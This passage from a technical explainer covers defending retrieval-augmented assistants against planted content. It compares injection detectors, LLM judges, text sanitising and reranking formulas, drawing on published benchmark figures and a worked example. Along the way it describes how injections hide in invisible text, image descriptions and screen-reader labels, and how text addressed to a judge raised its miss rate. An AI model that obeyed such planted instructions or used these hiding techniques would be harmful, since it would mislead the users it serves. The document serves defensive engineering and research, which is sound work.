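A correct origin also doesn't show that a record is complete or current. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) points out that binding only the origin of user messages still allows someone to replay, reorder or omit them. Similarly, if someone re-uploads last year's genuine notice about Mill Road to a document collection, its signature and publisher are both correct, and only the signed date shows that it is old.

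## Scoring whether a chunk is safe to show the model

A page's origin doesn't show whether someone has inserted an instruction into it, so a system also needs the safety score, s. This score covers three hazards: instructions aimed at the model, harmful content such as hate speech, and signs of manipulation such as odd strings optimized for the retriever. Most tools measure only one of these, so a builder has to know which one a tool measures.

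### Why one number is hard to calibrate

A safety score is calibrated if, for example, nine in ten of the chunks scoring 0.9 are safe. This is hard when one score covers instructions, harmful content and manipulation. Suppose the city runs a detector for each and averages their scores. Its security manual, which quotes an injection, might get 0 for instructions and 1 for the other two, while an abusive forum post might get 0 for harmful content and 1 for the rest. Both average 0.67, although the quoted injection could take over the assistant's answer and the post is mostly just unpleasant. A forum may also have hundreds of abusive posts and no injections, so the meaning of 0.67 would change from one channel to another.

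It is better to calibrate each detector separately on the operator's own chunks and to keep all three scores. If the ranking needs a single score s, the lowest of the three is safer than the average, because averaging lets a high score offset a low one.

A detector built to find injected instructions can also respond to how harmful the text sounds. In the preprint *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three released injection detectors, with each one's threshold set to flag 1% of honest prompts. The larger version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 missed 22% of the instructions that put scams or misinformation into a document, and 69% of those that changed the model's behaviour without harmful wording, for example by making it answer in another language. In a controlled comparison, this detector's score depended more on how harmful the text sounded than on whether the instruction was inside a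 document.

On average, the detectors gave the attacks they missed at least a 99% probability of being safe. A standard calibration test can hide this overconfidence when attacks are rare. For the scam and misinformation attacks, Prompt Guard 2's calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies, was 0.06 over all documents and 0.91 over the attacks alone. Only 60 of the 838 documents contained an attack, so a detector that called every document certainly safe would have had an overall error of 0.07. An operator should therefore check calibration on known attacks separately. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found a similar problem in nine detectors for harmful content, which were overconfident, and badly calibrated under attack.

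### Rules and hidden text

The easiest protection is to clean the text before cutting it into chunks. Web pages contain text that readers never see, including invisible passages, image descriptions, labels for screen readers and zero-width characters. A crawler may store all of it as ordinary text, so a comment that looks harmless to the city's moderators can still carry an instruction to the model. Sanitising removes hidden passages and risky page attributes. Unicode normalisation, as used here, removes invisible characters and replaces many look-alike ones with standard letters.

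*Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026), a four-page paper at the ACM Web Conference, tested both on 6,200 pages written in the style of social media. The table gives the share of queries on which the model followed the planted instruction.

| Where the instruction was | No defence | Sanitising | Normalisation | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden passages | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
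| Text placed off screen | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Image descriptions | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| Screen-reader labels | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Invisible characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Average | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% | 4.7% |

Each cleaning step works on the hiding places it was designed for and does almost nothing elsewhere, and neither helps much with screen-reader labels. The last column also includes a prompt that makes the model cite a retrieved passage for every sentence, so cleaning alone doesn't explain its results. The paper gives no attack success rate for the two cleaning steps together, but taking the better of the two rates for each hiding place gives an average of about 10%. Cleaning therefore probably accounts for roughly three-quarters of the total reduction.

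The protection is worth the small loss in ranking quality and speed. On clean data, sanitising and normalisation together lowered the mean reciprocal rank, which is higher when the first relevant result comes nearer the top, from 0.462 to 0.450. Sanitising added 31 milliseconds to a typical response time of one second, and normalisation added 5. On 2,350 real web pages, attacks adapted to the defences succeeded on 5.4% of queries with every defence switched on and 28.9% with none.

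Of the attacks that still succeeded, 49% were instructions in visible text, which cleaning does not remove. Pattern rules can catch some of these by comparing the text with a list of typical phrases, such as those that tell a model to ignore its instructions. The rules run in tens of microseconds, while a trained detector takes about 200 milliseconds, according to Karunanidhi. But they miss any wording that isn't on the list.

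### Trained detectors and language-model judges

An injection detector is a small language model trained on labelled examples of honest and injected text. It returns the probability, p, that a chunk contains an injection, and the builder can use 1 − p as the safety score. A judge is a general-purpose language model that answers a question about the chunk, such as whether the text tries to give the assistant orders. Its probability of answering "yes" can serve as p.

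In August 2026, Karunanidhi compared ten configurations on five collections of text. Two collections contained attacks, with 263 direct injections like those a user might type and 250 indirect ones like those an AI agent might find in a tool's output. The harmless text included 750 ordinary instructions and 339 sentences from NotInject, which deliberately includes words common in injections. The table omits a control with no protection, which flagged nothing, and a set of generated memory entries, where false-positive rates were close to those for ordinary text.

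| Configuration | Direct injections caught | Indirect injections caught | Honest text flagged: suspicious words | Honest text flagged: ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern rules | 14.4% | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| ProtectAI DeBERTa v2 | 41.4% | 66.0% | 42.8% | 3.9% |
| LLM Guard | 41.4% | 65.6% | 42.8% | 3.9% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 22.8% | 0% | 6.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 82.9% | 67.2% | 4.1% | 0.4% |
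| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 75.7% | 93.2% | 3.5% | 0% |
| Aegis, rules only | 14.4% | 62.0% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| Aegis with GPT-4o-mini | 67.7% | 74.4% | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| Aegis with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.1% | 83.2% | 3.5% | 0.1% |

The ProtectAI and LLM Guard detectors, both based on the DeBERTa model, flagged more than 40% of harmless sentences that contained suspicious words. A city that removed everything they flagged could lose much of its security manual. The judges caught more attacks with far fewer false alarms, and Claude Haiku 4.5 alone outperformed the full Aegis pipeline, which uses the same model.

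Aegis is the product of Karunanidhi's company, and its results need careful reading. The preprint's abstract pairs the 83.2% catch rate with a false-positive rate of 1.5%, but that is the rate for the rules alone. The full pipeline's false-positive rate is 3.5%. The rules' 62% catch rate for indirect injections also overstates how well they detect injections, as Karunanidhi points out. The injection rules caught none of these attacks. All 155 detections came from a stage that searches for passwords and other secrets, because the test attacks happened to contain strings that looked like credentials.

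A detector's catch rate also depends on its threshold. Prompt Guard 2 caught no indirect injections in this test. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) placed instructions from the same attack set in product names and adjusted the threshold to allow 1% false positives. Prompt Guard 2's two versions then caught 58% and 61%. The attacks were placed differently, but part of the gap probably comes from a very high default threshold. Published catch rates can also mislead because a detector may fail on planted text built differently from its training examples.

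False alarm rates vary with the kind of document. In Liu's tests on 7,504 ordinary chunks, ProtectAI's detector flagged 0.5% of web pages, 1.2% of business emails and 9.8% of software description files, which are full of markup. Removing the markup lowered the last figure to 4.2%, and lowered another detector's rate from 24.6% to 5.6%. The builder should therefore run the detector on plain text, after the cleaning step. Cleaning won't prevent false alarms caused by vocabulary. On a set of difficult but honest texts, *PIDS-Bench* (2026) measured false-positive rates of 23 to 28% for three trained detectors. Some texts that merely discussed security were flagged with near-certain scores.

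Newer judges face the same trade-off. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best F1 score of the prompted models on web pages, at about 91 out of 100. (F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are right.) But Astra flagged 14 to 15% of honest pages, while Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4 to 5%, with an F1 of 84 to 87. BrowseSafe-Guard, a small trained detector with 0.8 billion parameters, beat every prompted model on F1, with false-positive rates between 1 and 7%. In Karunanidhi's table the judges did best, so a builder can't assume that either kind is better. A small detector trained on similar documents is probably the better choice if one exists, and a judge is a reasonable start if not.

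A judge also reads the text it checks, so planted text can influence its verdict. In a test by Biswas, text addressed to the judge raised the share of attacks it missed from 71% to 81%. The same text made the attacks easier for two trained detectors to catch, and their miss rates fell from 56% to 4% and from 68% to 19%. Running a trained detector before the judge would therefore catch some attacks that the judge would miss.

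Detecting injections has to be a separate step, and the system has to act on the result before it fills the context, because the answering model may follow an injection that it could recognize. In 74% of the cases where a model in *BrowseSafe++* followed an injection, the same model flagged that injection as an attack when asked separately.

### A retriever trained for relevance and safety

Running a separate detector on each chunk takes time and adds another model to maintain. *ShieldRAG* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, peer-reviewed, at the AI conference AAAI in 2026) instead trains the retriever to produce a safety score along with the relevance score. The safety score is meant to detect toxic and otherwise harmful content.

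The safety scorer's training data starts with harmful texts from BeaverTails, a public dataset with human safety labels. GPT-4o rewrites each one as a harmless text on the same topic, and a smaller model learns from these pairs to generate more harmful examples. This generator and the scorer then improve in turn, as the generator produces examples that are harder to recognise and the scorer trains on them.

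The retriever still computes relevance, u, from the vectors of the query and the document. A small added network computes the safety score, s, from the document's vector. Since s doesn't depend on the query, an operator can calculate it for every chunk in advance. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

L = L_rank + L_safety

L_safety is large when the model mislabels safe and unsafe text. L_rank is large when the model's ranking of candidates moves away from the original retriever's, which stops it from becoming safe but useless. Finally, the system ranks documents by

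S = u + λs

where λ sets the weight of safety. It also discards documents that look too unsafe. The paper is inconsistent on this point. It defines s as the probability that a document is safe but says that the system discards documents whose s is too high. An implementation should discard those with a low s.

Yang and colleagues tested ShieldRAG on collections in which 0.05% of the documents were planted. On four question-answering sets, planted text reached the top five for 67 to 99% of queries with an ordinary retriever, and never with ShieldRAG. On three sets with attacks aimed at particular topics, ShieldRAG reduced the rate from 33–84% to 2–3%. On HotpotQA, the share of queries with a correct document in the top five was 75% before the attack, 7% during it and 76% with ShieldRAG. Averaged over the four question-answering sets, Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 42% to 9% under attack and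 returned to 42% with ShieldRAG, while GPT-4o lost 6 points under attack and regained them all.

The zeros show how well the method handles toxic text written to fool an ordinary retriever. Both attacks came from earlier work, so neither tests the method against an attacker who knows about the safety score. The safety score also wouldn't lead ShieldRAG to demote the waste firm's notice that Mill Road has closed, because the notice is polite and would get full credit for safety in the sum u + λs.

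### Relevance scores that are unstable

Signs of manipulation are another kind of evidence that a chunk is unsafe. If an attacker has tuned a passage token by token to suit the retriever, its high relevance score may depend on a few fragile features, while a genuine match usually depends on the whole passage. The preprint *ProGRank* (Yin, Qi and Cheng, 2026) tests for this fragility by slightly disturbing the relevance calculation and checking what changes.

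For each query and passage, ProGRank repeats the scoring 20 times, each time hiding a few of the passage's tokens or switching off random parts of the model. In each run it computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how the relevance score would respond to tiny changes in a small set of the model's weights. If the match is stable, the 20 gradients should point in similar directions. ProGRank measures their agreement as

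agreement = ‖average gradient‖ / √(average of ‖gradient‖²)

and sets a penalty of −log(agreement). Suppose there are only two runs, with gradients (1, 0) and (1, 0). The agreement is 1 and the penalty is 0. With gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1), the average is (0.5, 0.5), which has a length of 0.71, so the agreement is 0.71 and the penalty is 0.35. A second penalty, capped at 6, grows when the least typical runs lie far from the average.

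Only passages near the top can reach the context, so ProGRank tries to restrict the correction to them:

new score = score − w × (sum of the two penalties)

The weight w is calculated by subtracting a cut-off near the top of the pool from the passage's relevance score, then applying a sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The relevance scores are cosine similarities, which differ little within a pool, so w stays near 0.5 for most passages. In theory, it should be close to 1 for high-scoring passages and close to 0 for the rest. A passage 0.2 above the cut-off gets a w of 0.55, and one 0.2 below it gets 0.45, so the penalty applies almost equally to both. Multiplying the difference by 20 before applying the sigmoid would give weights of 0.98 and 0.02. The penalties can also be much larger than the similarity scores, so instability may affect the final order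 more than relevance does.

Yin, Qi and Cheng tested ProGRank on 100 queries from each of three question sets, with 50 clean passages per query. A language model graded the answers and judged 76 to 91% of the attacks successful without a defence, none with ProGRank, and 2 to 3% with ProGRank when the attacker had adapted to it. On clean data, answer quality with ProGRank fell from 0.440 to 0.304 on HotpotQA and from 0.235 to 0.202 on MS MARCO, but rose from 0.175 to 0.225 on Natural Questions, with a different measure for each set. A query took 4.7 seconds on average.

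That is too slow for most assistants, and the loss on HotpotQA is large. The attacks were also the kind that ProGRank is meant to find. For instance, the PoisonedRAG texts in its tests came from the version that tunes tokens against the retriever. The plain false passages in the original PoisonedRAG tests were not tuned this way, so there is little reason to expect their scores to be unstable. ProGRank does not claim that all planted text has unstable scores.

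### Plain false statements

Karunanidhi tested whether the full Aegis pipeline catches ordinary false text. For each of 120 questions about a user's past conversations, a language model wrote three short exchanges containing a wrong answer, such as that the user had 15 Spotify playlists when the real number was 20. The pipeline, which had caught 83.2% of indirect injections, refused none of the 360 exchanges. Even if the three exchanges for each question count as a single trial, the true refusal rate for such text is very probably below 3%.

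Karunanidhi argues that no detector could do much better from the text alone, because the only thing wrong with these statements is that they are false. The argument is strong for facts that could easily have been different. For example, the sentence "Mill Road closes at noon on Saturdays" can go from false to true if the city changes the hours. A detector that sees only the sentence must give it the same score before and after the change, so it is wrong one of those times.

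The argument is weaker for well-known facts. A language model used as a judge would probably reject a page saying that Paris is the capital of Spain, because it can draw on its training as well as the text. Training could not help in Karunanidhi's test, since no model could have learned how many playlists a user has. The PoisonedRAG questions were about public facts, so a judge might have caught some of those false answers. Contradictions or several near-copies can also reveal false text, though an attacker can avoid both. The result of 0 out of 360 is therefore a fair guide for private, local and recent facts, but too pessimistic for general knowledge. Karunanidhi acknowledges that the wider claim rests on argument, since he measured only one system.

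A system can check claims against outside evidence. *MIRAGE* (2026) compares the claims in 20 retrieved passages, filters out evidence full of contradictions, and uses the model's own knowledge when too little evidence is left. With fully polluted retrieval, it raised GPT-4o-mini's factuality score from 40% to 78%. But the same model scored 76% with no retrieval, so most of the gain came from no longer relying on bad passages. This fallback wouldn't help with a question about Mill Road if the model had no knowledge of it.

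An answer copied from a false passage agrees with the retrieved text, so checking for agreement isn't enough either. *FVA-RAG* (2025) therefore treats the first answer as a draft and searches for evidence against it. For the waste firm's claim, such a search might find the council's current timetable. But the search needs its own collection of sources, and *ADMIT* (2025) shows that attackers can poison the sources used by fact-checking systems too. Fact-checking answers Karunanidhi's argument, but only by using information from outside the chunk. Its result is only as good as the sources it uses, so a builder who adds it still needs the source trust score, t.

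### How many flags are right

A detector with few false positives can still be wrong most of the time if attacks are rare. Suppose an operator scans 100,000 chunks, of which 100 contain planted injections, using a detector that catches 83.2% of them. It correctly flags about 83. If it also flags 0.1% of the 99,900 honest chunks, that adds about 100 false alarms, and the share of flags that are right is

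83.2 / (83.2 + 99.9) = 0.45

At a false-positive rate of 3.5%, there are nearly 3,500 false alarms and the share drops to about 2%.

Both rates come from the full Aegis pipeline in Karunanidhi's benchmark, the lower on ordinary text and the higher on harmless sentences containing suspicious words. Most collections would have a rate between the two. If 2% of the city's chunks discussed security and the rest were ordinary, the overall false-positive rate would be about 0.17% and a third of the flags would be correct.

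The lower rate is also uncertain, because 0.1% of 750 texts is a single false alarm. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.7%, and then only about one flag in ten would be right. Another experiment with a larger sample found a similar rate. Aegis refused 109 of 124,462 ordinary chat exchanges, or 0.09%, all as suspected leaks of passwords or similar secrets. But the language-model stage normally skips trusted private content like this, so the figure mainly describes the rules. These calculations all assume that the planted chunks are injections. If they were plain false statements like Karunanidhi's 360, almost no flags would be correct.

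### Removing a flagged chunk or demoting it

At the lower false-positive rate, an operator that removes every flagged chunk loses 1.2 legitimate chunks for each injection it stops. At the higher rate, it loses 42. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what an injection could do. A city whose assistant can issue refunds might accept losing 42 chunks to stop one attack, but a city whose assistant only gives opening hours probably shouldn't, especially since most of the lost chunks would be about a few subjects. Even at the lower rate, an employee who asks about document security might not get the one useful chunk.

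Demotion is gentler than removal because a flagged chunk moves down the list but can still reach the context if little else answers the question, which is often true of the page the employee needs. Demotion also makes better use of an imperfect score. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) distinguishes a detector's ability to rank attacks above honest text from its ability to make allow-or-block decisions with few false alarms, and the two can differ greatly. For instructions that changed the model's behaviour without harmful wording, one judge Biswas tested gave a randomly chosen attack a higher risk score than a randomly chosen honest document 91% of the time. Yet it missed 80% of those attacks at a threshold set on other data, so its scores would have been useful for demotion but nearly useless for removal at that threshold.

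Demotion protects less against an injection than against a poor source. The model can weigh a poor source in fifth place against four better ones, but an injection may work from any position in the context. A sensible policy is to demote a chunk when the evidence of an injection is weak and exclude it when the evidence is strong, such as hidden instructions or agreement between a trained detector and a judge. A gate in the scoring rule can handle the exclusion. A high safety score s should never raise a chunk's rank, though, because detectors give near-perfect scores to the attacks they miss.

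Chunks kept out of the context should stay in the collection and go to a review queue, since many will be legitimate. For the security manual, a reviewer can approve the flagged page once and record the approval with the page's hash, so that the system checks the page again after any edit. Approval means only that the page belongs in the collection. A quoted injection can still mislead the model, so the system should also mark the passage as quoted material or replace the example with a description of it.

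## Combining the three scores into one ranking

Once every chunk has a relevance score r, a safety score s and a source trust score t, the reranker can add the scores, multiply them, or remove chunks that fall below a minimum and rank the rest. The rule determines how much more relevant an attacker's chunk must be to outrank one from a better source, and how much honest text the system loses in exchange for that protection. Every rule requires the operator to first fetch enough chunks and put the scores on fixed scales.

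### Fetching more chunks than the model will read

If the retriever returns five chunks and the context holds five, reranking changes their order but all five still reach the model. In an attack like PoisonedRAG, where planted texts took nearly all of the retrieved places, reranking would have almost no genuine text to promote. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon therefore fetch three times as many documents as the model will receive, so a context of five comes from a pool of fifteen. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) rescores only the five chunks the retriever returned, so it can drop a planted chunk but has no genuine one to replace it with.

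The right pool size depends on how many chunks an attacker could plant for one question. If n planted chunks all match the query better than every legitimate one, the pool must hold n + 5 chunks to include five legitimate ones. A pool of fifteen is therefore large enough for ten planted chunks, provided the scoring rule then picks the five legitimate ones.

Giving the model a longer context doesn't replace reranking, because the planted chunks stay in it. Mohanty and colleagues note that the PoisonedRAG attack still succeeded on 41% of questions when the system retrieved fifty texts.

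A larger pool takes longer to rerank because the reranker has to score every extra chunk. It also contains more chunks that have little to do with the question, and some of them will come from trusted sources. A minimum relevance score keeps out the least relevant of these chunks.

### Putting the scores on fixed scales

Relevance scores come in different ranges. Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1, while BM25 has no upper limit. Search systems that combine two such scores usually rescale each one for every query:

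rescaled r = (r − lowest r) / (highest r − lowest r)

The lowest and highest values are those among the candidates for that query. *An Analysis of Fusion Functions for Hybrid Retrieval* (Bruch, Gai and Ingber, 2022) describes this as the standard method. *Bringing Agentic Search to Earth Observation Data Discovery* (2026) still uses it to combine keyword and neural scores.

Min-max rescaling of the relevance scores is a poor choice when one of the other scores is trust. The best match always gets 1.0, even if nothing in the pool answers the question, so a minimum relevance score no longer works. Rescaling also changes the weight of relevance in a way that is easy to miss, because dividing the relevance score r by its range has the same effect as dividing its weight by that range.

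Suppose a builder gives rescaled relevance a weight of 0.6 and trust a weight of 0.2. For one query, the original relevance scores run from 0.50 to 0.90, so the weight on the original score is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. For another, they run from 0.70 to 0.80, so the weight is 0.6/0.1 = 6. If an official page's trust score is 0.6 higher than a planted chunk's, the page gains 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 from trust in both cases. That cancels a lead for the planted chunk in original relevance of 0.12/1.5 = 0.08 for the first query, but only 0.12/6 = 0.02 for the second.

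Bruch and colleagues prefer a steadier version that replaces the lowest score in the pool with the lowest possible score, which is −1 for cosine similarity and 0 for BM25. It still depends on the highest score in the pool, which an attacker can set by planting the best match. They also found that the choice of scaling mattered little because it mostly changed which weight worked best. But they combined keyword and embedding scores and rescaled both for each query. A trust score of 0.9 means the same for every query, so rescaling only the relevance score for each query changes the balance between relevance and trust.

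It is safer to fix both ends of the scale once. The operator can look at the relevance scores for a few hundred ordinary queries, choose which scores map to 0 and 1, and clip anything outside that range. A chunk's score then depends only on the chunk and the query, not on the other chunks in the pool.

Some systems combine ranks instead of scores, so they don't need to put the scores on a common scale. Reciprocal rank fusion gives each chunk 1/(60 + rank) for each score and adds the results. This ignores the size of the gaps between scores, so the chunk ranked first for relevance gets the same credit whether it is slightly or far more relevant than the second. A weighted sum of the scores produced better rankings than reciprocal rank fusion in most of the tests by Bruch and colleagues.

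### Six chunks for one query

The simplest rule for the three scores is a weighted sum, with weights that add up to 1:

score = w_r × r + w_s × s + w_t × t

A product multiplies them instead:

score = r × s × t

An invented example shows how the two differ. A resident asks when Mill Road closes on Saturdays. The city has already corrected its page, which now gives four o'clock. The pool holds six chunks, and the context has room for three. Each column heading lists the weights for relevance, safety and trust, in that order.

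| Chunk | r | s | t | Sum, 0.6/0.2/0.2 | Sum, 0.4/0.2/0.4 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: official page with the hours | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.838 | 0.862 | 0.667 |
| B: internal FAQ | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.774 | 0.766 | 0.492 |
| C: honest forum post | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.3 | 0.732 | 0.628 | 0.221 |
| D: planted claim that the site has closed | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.3 | 0.798 | 0.672 | 0.251 |
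| E: planted instruction to recommend a van | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.620 | 0.500 | 0.027 |
| F: official page on bin collections | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.700 | 0.770 | 0.470 |

Ranking by relevance alone selects D, E and C, so the model receives two planted chunks and nothing from the city. With weights of 0.6 for relevance, 0.2 for safety and 0.2 for trust, the top three are A, D and B. The official page (A) now comes first, but the false claim (D) is second. Shifting weight from relevance to trust (0.4, 0.2 and 0.4) removes D and gives A, F and B. Multiplying the three scores selects the same chunks in the order A, B, F.

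Both rules that keep D out let F in, although F doesn't mention Mill Road. An irrelevant page does much less harm than a false one, but it takes a place that a useful chunk could have had. In Li and Chen's tests, putting too much weight on trust brought in trusted but less relevant documents and slightly lowered accuracy.

The table also shows the effect of rescaling relevance scores within each query. With weights of 0.6 for rescaled relevance, 0.2 for safety and 0.2 for source trust, the top three become D, A and C, and E, which contains the planted instruction, comes fourth. If the retriever hadn't fetched F, an irrelevant page, the lowest relevance score in the pool would be B's 0.74, and the top three would be D, E and A.

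### Why the honest forum post can't beat the false claim

C is true and D is false, yet D ranks above C in every column. The two chunks have the same safety and trust scores, and D has the higher relevance score, so D comes out ahead under any rule where a higher score always helps. Such rules include every weighted sum with a positive weight on relevance, every product of positive scores, and any learned formula that increases with all three scores. A rule could put C first only by penalising chunks for matching the query too well, which would also demote the true chunks that match it best.

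C therefore can't enter a context of three unless D is there too. A builder who wants honest forum posts without the planted ones needs information that separates them, such as a trust score for each author. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, D's relevance lead of 0.11 adds 0.6 × 0.11 = 0.066 to its combined score relative to C's, so C's author needs a trust score more than 0.066/0.2 = 0.33 above D's. If both authors start at 0.3, and the operator counts that starting score as ten earlier reports, ten good reports and no bad ones would raise C's author to 13/20 = 0.65. C would then rank second, with D just behind in third.

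The other way is to compare chunks with each other. D contradicts both A and B, while C agrees with A. A rule that scores one chunk at a time can't use these comparisons unless an earlier step has turned them into a score.

### The margin of a weighted sum

The margin is the lead in relevance that a less trusted or less safe chunk needs in order to outrank a better one. For a weighted sum, it follows directly from the formula. Call the better chunk X and its rival Y. X stays ahead as long as

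w_r × r_X + w_s × s_X + w_t × t_X > w_r × r_Y + w_s × s_Y + w_t × t_Y

Moving the relevance terms to one side and dividing by w_r gives

r_Y − r_X < (w_t × trust gap + w_s × safety gap) / w_r

Here the trust gap is t_X − t_Y and the safety gap is s_X − s_Y. The right-hand side is the margin.

A scores 0.6 higher than D on trust and 0.05 higher on safety. With weights of 0.6 for relevance and 0.2 each for safety and trust, D must beat A on relevance by a margin of more than (0.12 + 0.01)/0.6 = 0.22 to overtake it. D leads by only 0.15, so it stays behind. B's trust score is only 0.4 above D's, which lowers the margin to 0.15, and D overtakes B with a lead of 0.19. The margin therefore depends on which two source types are compared. It may be large enough to keep the city's web pages above a forum but too small to keep its internal FAQ above one.

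With weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, the margin between A and D grows to 0.63, as does the margin between F and D. D's relevance lead of 0.38 over F, the bin-collection page, is then too small to rank D higher. F also ranks narrowly above B, because F's trust score is 0.2 higher. That gives a margin of 0.20, and B's relevance lead is only 0.19.

The range of useful weights can be narrow. If the safety weight stays at 0.2, any relevance weight between 0.42 and 0.55 puts A and B in the first two places. Third place goes to F when the relevance weight is below 0.5 and to D when it is above.

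Karunanidhi derives the same margin for Aegis, but he writes w_s for the weight of semantic similarity, which is w_r here, and his formula for the margin has no separate safety score. One sentence in his preprint reverses the inequality, but a figure caption states it correctly. Aegis's sum also includes terms for a memory's age, past usefulness and provenance metadata. Each extra term adds its weight times its gap to the numerator, so an old official page could lose part of its margin to a fresh forum post.

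A builder can calculate the margin in a minute, but it is easy to forget to do so. Aegis shipped with a margin of 0.175, which is smaller than the 0.32 lead in relevance that the planted text had in Karunanidhi's tests.

### What a product does differently

In a product, ratios matter instead of differences. X stays ahead of Y as long as

r_Y / r_X < (s_X × t_X) / (s_Y × t_Y)

For A and D, the right-hand side is 0.855/0.27 = 3.17. D would need a relevance score of 3.17 × 0.78 = 2.47 to overtake A, but the scale ends at 1. A page with A's safety and trust would beat D even with a relevance score of 0.30. Multiplying the scores therefore penalizes low safety or trust more than the simple formula suggests, and a minimum relevance score matters more than it does when the scores are added.

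The effect is even stronger with embedding models whose similarity scores are close together. If the scores in a pool run from 0.7 to 0.9, the largest relevance ratio is 0.9/0.7 = 1.29. Among equally safe chunks, one from a source with a trust score of 0.9 then always ranks above one from a source with a score below 0.7, and relevance matters mostly for ordering chunks from equally trusted sources.

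Multiplying the scores also causes a problem when one of them is zero. Aegis gives all untrusted web content a trust value of 0, which is harmless when the scores are added. If they were multiplied, every such page would score 0, and the system could not tell relevant pages from irrelevant ones. The lowest trust value should therefore be well above zero when scores are multiplied.

A builder can reduce the effect of trust on the product by raising t to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 1/4, D's trust factor rises from 0.3 to 0.74, while A's rises only from 0.9 to 0.97. The top three in the example become A, B and D. The power controls how much trust affects the ranking, as the trust weight does in a sum, and choosing it needs the same care.

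### Why injected instructions need a gate

In a weighted sum, a high score on one measure can make up for a low score on another. This is reasonable for trust, since a very relevant post from a little-known source may be worth reading. But it is dangerous when the text contains injected instructions, which can work from anywhere in the context.

Suppose E is a comment on the city's own page, and the crawler has wrongly given it the page's trust score of 0.9. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, its combined score rises from 0.62 to 0.74. E now ranks fourth, above the honest forum post, so a context of four chunks would include it even though its safety score is still 0.10. Multiplying the scores works better, leaving E last with 0.08. But if the retriever finds only a few chunks on an obscure subject, even the lowest-ranked one reaches the model.

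A gate removes the chunk before ranking:

if s < g, exclude the chunk
otherwise, score = w_r × r + w_t × t

With g = 0.5, the safety gate excludes E regardless of its other scores. With weights of 0.75 for relevance and 0.25 for trust, the remaining texts rank A, D, B, C, F. D still passes the gate, and so would an injection that the detector misses.

The rule gives no credit for a high safety score, but chunks with weak evidence of an injection can lose points in a zone above the gate:

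score = w_r × r + w_t × t − w_s × max(0, s₀ − s)

If s₀ is 0.8, a chunk with a safety score of 0.6 loses w_s × 0.2, and chunks at 0.8 or above lose nothing. This penalty also softens the cutoff at the threshold, where a chunk at 0.49 is removed and one at 0.51 would otherwise rank as if it were safe.

A gate on trust is harder to justify, because it would remove honest forum posts along with planted ones. It makes more sense where a wrong answer could do serious harm and good sources are plentiful. *RAG-H*, Ceraku's paper in the 2026 proceedings of a European cyber-security conference, proposes such a gate for assistants that help security analysts. The system rejects low-trust documents when they arrive and labels medium-trust ones as low confidence. For each query, it shortlists documents by cosine similarity, then orders them by credibility alone, based on how well other documents support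 each one. A separate step deletes lines that match known injection patterns.

Relevance doesn't affect the ranking after the shortlist is made, so a longer shortlist can let a less relevant document come first. If all six chunks in the example were shortlisted and credibility equalled t, the official page with the hours would tie with the official page on bin collections. Ceraku tested the design on 300 documents, 90 of them planted. The median share of planted documents in the top five fell from about 0.6 to 0.4, so a typical context still contained two planted documents.

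### A published product: similarity times source type

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon multiply a document's cosine similarity by a fixed value for its source type, from 0.95 for peer-reviewed work to 0.30 for AI-generated text. They do not include a safety score.

Their test used 120 health documents, including ten that they had written to be misleading and labelled as user-generated or AI-generated. Across ten queries, the share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 0.48 with ranking by similarity alone to 0.72 with the combined score. The combined score also put a relevant document first for every query, which similarity alone had not done. The share of misleading documents fell only from 0.32 to 0.28. It dropped for four queries, stayed the same for four and rose for two.

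The ten contexts had fifty places in total. Relevant documents went from 24 places to 36 and planted ones from 16 to 14, so most of the improvement came from replacing other off-topic documents. This is probably because the relevant documents in this collection came mainly from highly rated source types, so the source value also helped indicate relevance. In a collection where forums hold many of the answers, the same rule could lower the share of relevant documents.

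The small fall in planted documents looks odd at first, because the formula is so strict. A user-generated document can have a similarity of at most 1, so its score is at most 0.40. A peer-reviewed document with similarity p scores 0.95 × p. The user-generated one can therefore win only if

p < 0.40 / 0.95 = 0.42

A planted post with a more typical similarity of 0.8 could outrank a peer-reviewed document only if that document's similarity was below 0.34. The planted documents that stayed in the top five probably did so because the pool contained fewer than five trusted documents on the subject, a shortage that no weighting can fix.

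According to the paper, the two queries that got worse may have done so because reweighting pushed down honest documents from poorly rated sources and made room for planted ones. For example, an honest document of unknown origin with a similarity of 0.80 scores 0.80 × 0.35 = 0.28. A planted user post with a similarity of 0.75 scores 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.30 and ranks higher, so small differences between the lowest source values decide the order in such cases.

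The paper also tests three sets of values on four of the queries. When the highest and lowest values were only 0.25 apart, the share of relevant documents rose from 0.50 to 0.55. It reached 0.80 with both the standard spread of 0.65 and a spread of 0.89. The paper concludes that its results don't depend on choosing these exact values. But four queries give only twenty places in the rankings, so the step from 0.50 to 0.55 is a single document. The test varied how far apart the values were, but the paper doesn't report the share of planted documents at each spread. With ten queries in all, the paper includes no significance test and calls its results exploratory.

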